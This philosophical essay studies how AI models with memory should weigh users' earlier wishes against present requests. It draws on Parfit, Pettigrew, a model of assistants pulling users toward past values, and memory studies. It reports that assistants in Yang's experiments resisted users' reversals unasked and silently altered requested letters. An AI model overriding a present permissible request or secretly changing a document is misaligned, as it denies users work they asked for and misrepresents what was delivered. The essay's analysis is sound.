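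Many participants weren't firmly committed to cancelling. In the group whose assistant followed instructions, 26 of 60 preferred suspension in the end. Only seven people in that group didn't send the cancellation letter, so at least 19 sent it and afterwards said they would rather suspend. People seem to have sent whatever letter the assistant gave them. The altered letter probably changed some minds too, since 70% of the group given it preferred suspension, compared with 43% of the first group.

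The design made alterations easy to miss or let pass. Participants could approve the letter, request changes or hold it, but they couldn't edit it themselves, and no real money was at stake. Yang also excluded 125 people after a technical problem with the study platform, but the results were similar when they were included.

In the study, citing a participant's earlier reasons did not clearly make a challenge more effective. When the assistant questioned the decision and cited those reasons, 47% of participants sent a letter, compared with 55% when it questioned the decision without citing them. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

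None of Yang's experiments tested stored memory. The models were given the whole earlier conversation, while an assistant with memory usually works from short notes written weeks or months before. Those notes might influence a model less than ten rounds of discussion would, or more if they summarize years of similar statements. Each test also used a single scenario, and companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

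Yang recommends that an assistant follow a permissible request even if it departs from the user's history, and that it tell the user, outside the document, about any important change it makes and get approval for it. Asking first has a drawback, since only 61% of participants sent a letter when the assistant began by asking whether they wanted its view. Pointing out a change after writing the document would interrupt less. If the warehouse applicant asks for a letter saying that he no longer works nights, but the assistant writes that he would prefer days, it should point out the change above the draft, before he sends it.

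## Which version of the user an assistant should follow

The executive in Yang's experiments never asked the model to hold him to his earlier opinion, but some people do ask for that. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise to refuse even if he later wants it revoked. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think of the man asking her to revoke the document as only a later self of the husband she knew.

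By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document. She must either break her promise or refuse a sane man who wants to keep his own inheritance.

An assistant with memory can face a similar choice. In January, a man tells it to refuse if he ever asks for help with betting. In June, he asks it to find him a betting site.

### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

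Most of us think that a person who receives a promise can cancel it unless his judgment is impaired. Parfit accepts this. If a man makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, the friend may refuse, because addiction has affected the man's judgment. The Russian, by contrast, is calm, has thought the matter over, and is no longer a socialist.

Parfit bases his explanation of why the wife might still refuse on his account of personal identity. He thinks the connections of memory, character and intention between different parts of a life are what matters in survival, and that these connections can be strong or weak. Where they are weak enough, we can describe one life as a series of selves, much as historians divide a country's history into periods. On this view, the wife made her promise to the young man, and her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it,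 just as he could not release her from a promise to somebody who has died.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the same account undermines the young man's plan. Parfit also thinks it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If the middle-aged man is a separate self, the estates are his, and the young man had no right to give them away. Beck adds that the wife will have changed over twenty years too, so the promise may no longer bind her. And if her young husband is as good as dead, she is now his widow, and the document gives a say only to his wife.

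Beck's objection seems right about the estates. It doesn't apply to the cigarettes, because the friend can refuse without supposing the smoker has become somebody else. An assistant therefore has good reason to follow an earlier request when something is clouding the user's judgment, and much less reason when the user has changed his mind.

### Temptation and lasting change

An assistant can't see whether a user's judgment is clouded, but it may be able to tell how long a change in the user's preferences lasts. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes temptation as a short-lived change in preferences. At 1 p.m. he wants five minutes on social media. He would rather have none than thirty, but he knows that once he logs on he'll want thirty and later regret them. If he installs an app at 12:59 that logs him off after five minutes, the outcome matches what he wants both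 before and after the temptation. A gambler can do the same by telling a casino not to let him play beyond a certain point.

The app also takes away an option he would have chosen at 1:05. Many philosophers think removing people's options makes them less autonomous. Pettigrew replies that this may depend on whether autonomy belongs to the self at 1:05 or to the whole person, who mostly endorses the arrangement. He leaves the question open.

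Other changes don't reverse. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and changes their core preferences or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example, and becoming a parent is another. Paul argues that nobody can rationally choose such an experience by comparing how good life would be with and without it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, her reasons are that people don't know what the experience will be like and that it will change how they value things. An assistant is in an even worse position if all its notes about a user date from before she had children.

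Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks that a rational choice is still possible if the person takes a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In his example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or join the police. Suppose she and her past self rate conservation work at 6 and police work at 2. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more and rate her job at 18. If her future self gets weight a, the average for police work is

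2(1 − a) + 18a = 2 + 16a

which is higher than 6 if a is more than a quarter. If she chooses conservation, her rating stays at 6 throughout.

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how much weight a person can give each of their past, present and future selves. He suggests giving more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one, such as those that share its memories or values. He also argues that past selves can have a claim if they made sacrifices from which the present self benefits. A woman who spent years practising for a career in music, and then suddenly prefers physics, may reasonably give some weight to what she wanted during those years.

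In a case much like the Russian's, Fernando can commit 10% of his pension to charity now, although he expects to want the money for his children when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should commit it, because a future self with such different values deserves less weight. But the retired Fernando could use the same reasoning to discount his younger self. The method helps whichever self is deciding, but a wife or an assistant can't use it to choose which self to obey.

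### A model of assistants that hold users back

Even if nobody has asked an assistant to preserve an earlier self, it might do so by accident. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model this with three quantities. V is what the user values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the set of values that would suit the user's surroundings best. For one user, leaving out friends and random variation, each step changes V and M as follows:

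new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant's picture is thus a running average of the user's past values, updated at speed λ. The user learns from the surroundings at rate w, while the assistant pulls the user towards its picture with strength α.

Suppose the surroundings change at a steady speed v. In the end all three quantities move at that speed, with the user behind the surroundings and the assistant behind the user. For M to move at speed v, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant is v/λ behind the user. For V to move at speed v,

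w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v

Substituting v/λ for V − M gives the user's lag:

E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

With Tomašev and colleagues' default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the lag is 0.08. It would be 0.04 without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updates five times as fast (λ = 0.5), the lag falls to 0.048, which removes most of the lag added by the pull but not all of it.

The user would have trouble noticing the pull. At the default values, the assistant's picture is 0.02 behind the user, however hard the assistant pulls. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its picture stops matching them, but a gap of 0.02 leaves the chance of use at 99.8%. A developer who checked only whether the picture matched the user would find it equally accurate with or without the pull, even though the pull had doubled the user's lag.

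The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured α. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. The experiment is evidence that assistants can influence users, but not that assistants pull users back towards their own past.

Their conclusion also depends on assuming that users are better off when their values keep up with their surroundings. By that measure, the Russian's loss of his ideals might count as successful adaptation to life as a landowner, and his wife's refusal as a harmful delay. In the model, a man whose friends all bet would have less utility if he resisted their influence. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social processes may sometimes be morally necessary. A pull towards earlier values could benefit a user who wants to resist.

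One proposal is to reduce the pull, and update faster, whenever the user falls behind changes in their surroundings. In a simulation of a sudden shock, this frees a user whom a constant pull would have trapped. But a real assistant would first need to know which values suit the user's surroundings, and the user is often still trying to work that out. Updating faster without making that judgment seems a safer way to use the result.

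### What users say they want from memory

People who regularly talk to AI companions, chatbots that play a lasting character, complain about some of the same things. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users, eight of them mainly about memory. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another asked for something iced and got a reminder not to have cold drinks. One had corrected a companion for treating them as introverted in every situation. One user preferred that the system not keep a temporary mood at all, but said that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

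The eight users wanted their companions to remember some things. One liked being asked whether the jasmine she had mentioned was dry yet, and others resented having to repeat themselves. Some wanted to edit what the system had stored, and one wanted it to ask before using a memory. Eight people are too few to show how common these wishes are, but they mostly objected to old information overriding what they were doing or saying now.

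*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a larger study, tested whether people prefer answers that use what an assistant remembers. In it, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used facts about them. When the model had ordinary instructions to use relevant memories, people preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other answer 42%. When the instructions encouraged it to use memories wherever possible, those figures were 35% and 49%.

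The researchers chose pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the figures don't describe everyday use. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the personalised answer 45% of the time, while an AI judge chose it 67% of the time and a model built to score answers 81%. A developer who relied on such judges would train an assistant to bring up the past more than users like.

Models also often use memories they should ignore. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and four models could tell when a stored preference should affect the answer to a request. For example, a taste for music with a strong beat shouldn't affect a request for something to fall asleep to. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time and the models 6% to 38% of the time. GPT-5, the most advanced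 of the four, scored 12%. Newer models may do better. The test also measured judgments of relevance rather than change, since someone who wants quiet music tonight may still love a strong beat.

Guo and colleagues turned their interviews into instructions for an AI companion. Before using a memory, the companion should check that the information is still true, that the user permits this use, that it would improve the answer, that the timing is right, and that it isn't inferring more from the memory than the memory shows. Two AI judges preferred the resulting answers overall, though not clearly for the GPT and Claude models. No users rated the answers.

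In these instructions, a new statement replaces an old one, and a standing agreement to ask first is binding. The two rules conflict when the user says he wants to cancel the agreement, as in the Russian's case.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that bear on the conflict. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term wellbeing. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards the user's autonomy. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec has a more definite procedure. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

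Both approaches favour the present user. OpenAI's would suit someone who mentioned a goal and has since dropped it, but it fits less well when the user has asked the assistant in advance to refuse a later request. If the Russian's wife followed it, she would remind him of his old ideals and then revoke the document.

### Present requests and past wishes

An assistant has good reasons to follow the user's present request. The user will live with the result and knows things about his life that the assistant's notes leave out. The assistant often can't tell growth from a lapse, because both depart from the record. In Yang's tests, models resisted reversals without being asked to, so developers who gave them more authority to resist would probably get more unwanted refusals. Users also have a claim to be treated as people who can change, as some philosophers think parole applicants do.

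Users' later gratitude doesn't show that an assistant followed the right version of them. Pettigrew describes a government that secretly manipulates a man into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and is glad he was manipulated, but his gratitude doesn't make the manipulation acceptable, because it produced the values he now judges it by. An assistant that kept someone in an old career could likewise earn their thanks by shaping their values.

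One argument for following a user's earlier request is that people sometimes want to be bound by it. If an assistant always obeys the latest message, a man who knows he is weak on Saturday afternoons can't use it to protect himself. His request in January was also a free choice, so ignoring it in June overrides him too. The latest request may not be especially authentic, since an advertisement or a persuasive chatbot may have prompted it a minute ago.

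This argument supports only limits that the user has chosen. A man who asks an assistant to refuse certain requests gives it some authority over what he asks later, but without that, it would be presumptuous to refuse him because his notes happen to record that he disliked gambling. The assistant should therefore follow the present request by default, except where the user deliberately set a limit and knows how to lift it.

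### Three hard cases

The man who asked in January to be kept from betting has set such a limit. If the assistant gives him a betting site as soon as he asks for one, his earlier request was pointless. If it refuses for good, he still won't be able to get its help in five years, when he may want to place a small bet on a horse race with colleagues. A delay is better than either. As with a block on betting videos, he could agree in January that lifting the limit takes a week, so that he only has to wait that long if he has really changed his mind.

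If he didn't agree to any terms in January, the assistant could remind him of what he said, decline for the day and explain how to lift the limit. It should refuse openly rather than pretend it can't find a site. He can still find one himself in seconds, so the refusal does little more than give him a pause, which also limits the harm if the assistant has misjudged him.

When a user has left a religion, by contrast, the assistant should follow her new view immediately. Suppose she once asked the assistant to encourage her faith if she began to doubt, and now says that she no longer believes. Waiting a week would subject her to seven days of unwanted encouragement and prevent no harm. If she returns to her faith, she can tell the assistant. Pettigrew's examples of late conversion support following her now. He thinks that a lifelong atheist who wants a priest out of terror on his deathbed has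 probably not changed his values, but that a woman who found God on a trip to the Vatican, and was fatally injured on the way home, may call for one. The assistant should follow a genuine change, and a considered statement made in ordinary circumstances is good evidence of one.

Her case is also an argument against averaging. If the assistant modeled her with a running average and set λ to 0.1, it would still treat her as 35% religious after ten updates. An answer for someone who is 35% religious suits neither the believer she was nor the person she is now. The assistant should replace the old belief at once and keep it only as a fact about her past. It could use that fact if she wants help with a letter to her parents, but should leave it out of its suggestions for the weekend.

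If a user once disclosed thoughts of suicide, that disclosure is evidence about her safety rather than an instruction from an earlier self, and the assistant has to judge when it is still relevant. It shouldn't affect an answer about a birthday cake. But if she asks how many painkillers are dangerous, the question is more worrying than it would be from most people, and the assistant has reason to ask how she is and offer help before treating it as routine.

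She may also say the period is over and she doesn't want to hear about it again. In ordinary conversation the assistant should comply, and Guo and colleagues would rule out hints as well as open mentions. Under Anthropic's constitution, users can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. A request about painkillers could be such a sign, and a mistake could kill her, so her request shouldn't stop the assistant from checking.

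Deciding how long the disclosure should count is harder. By default, Claude does not save health information, which keeps an old crisis from becoming a label but also means a new conversation may start without the warning. A developer who does keep the information needs an estimate of how quickly it becomes less informative, like the estimates of clean time after an arrest, because any cut-off is otherwise a guess. Erring towards a long cut-off carries a risk too, because a user who expects one bad night to count for years may not mention the next.
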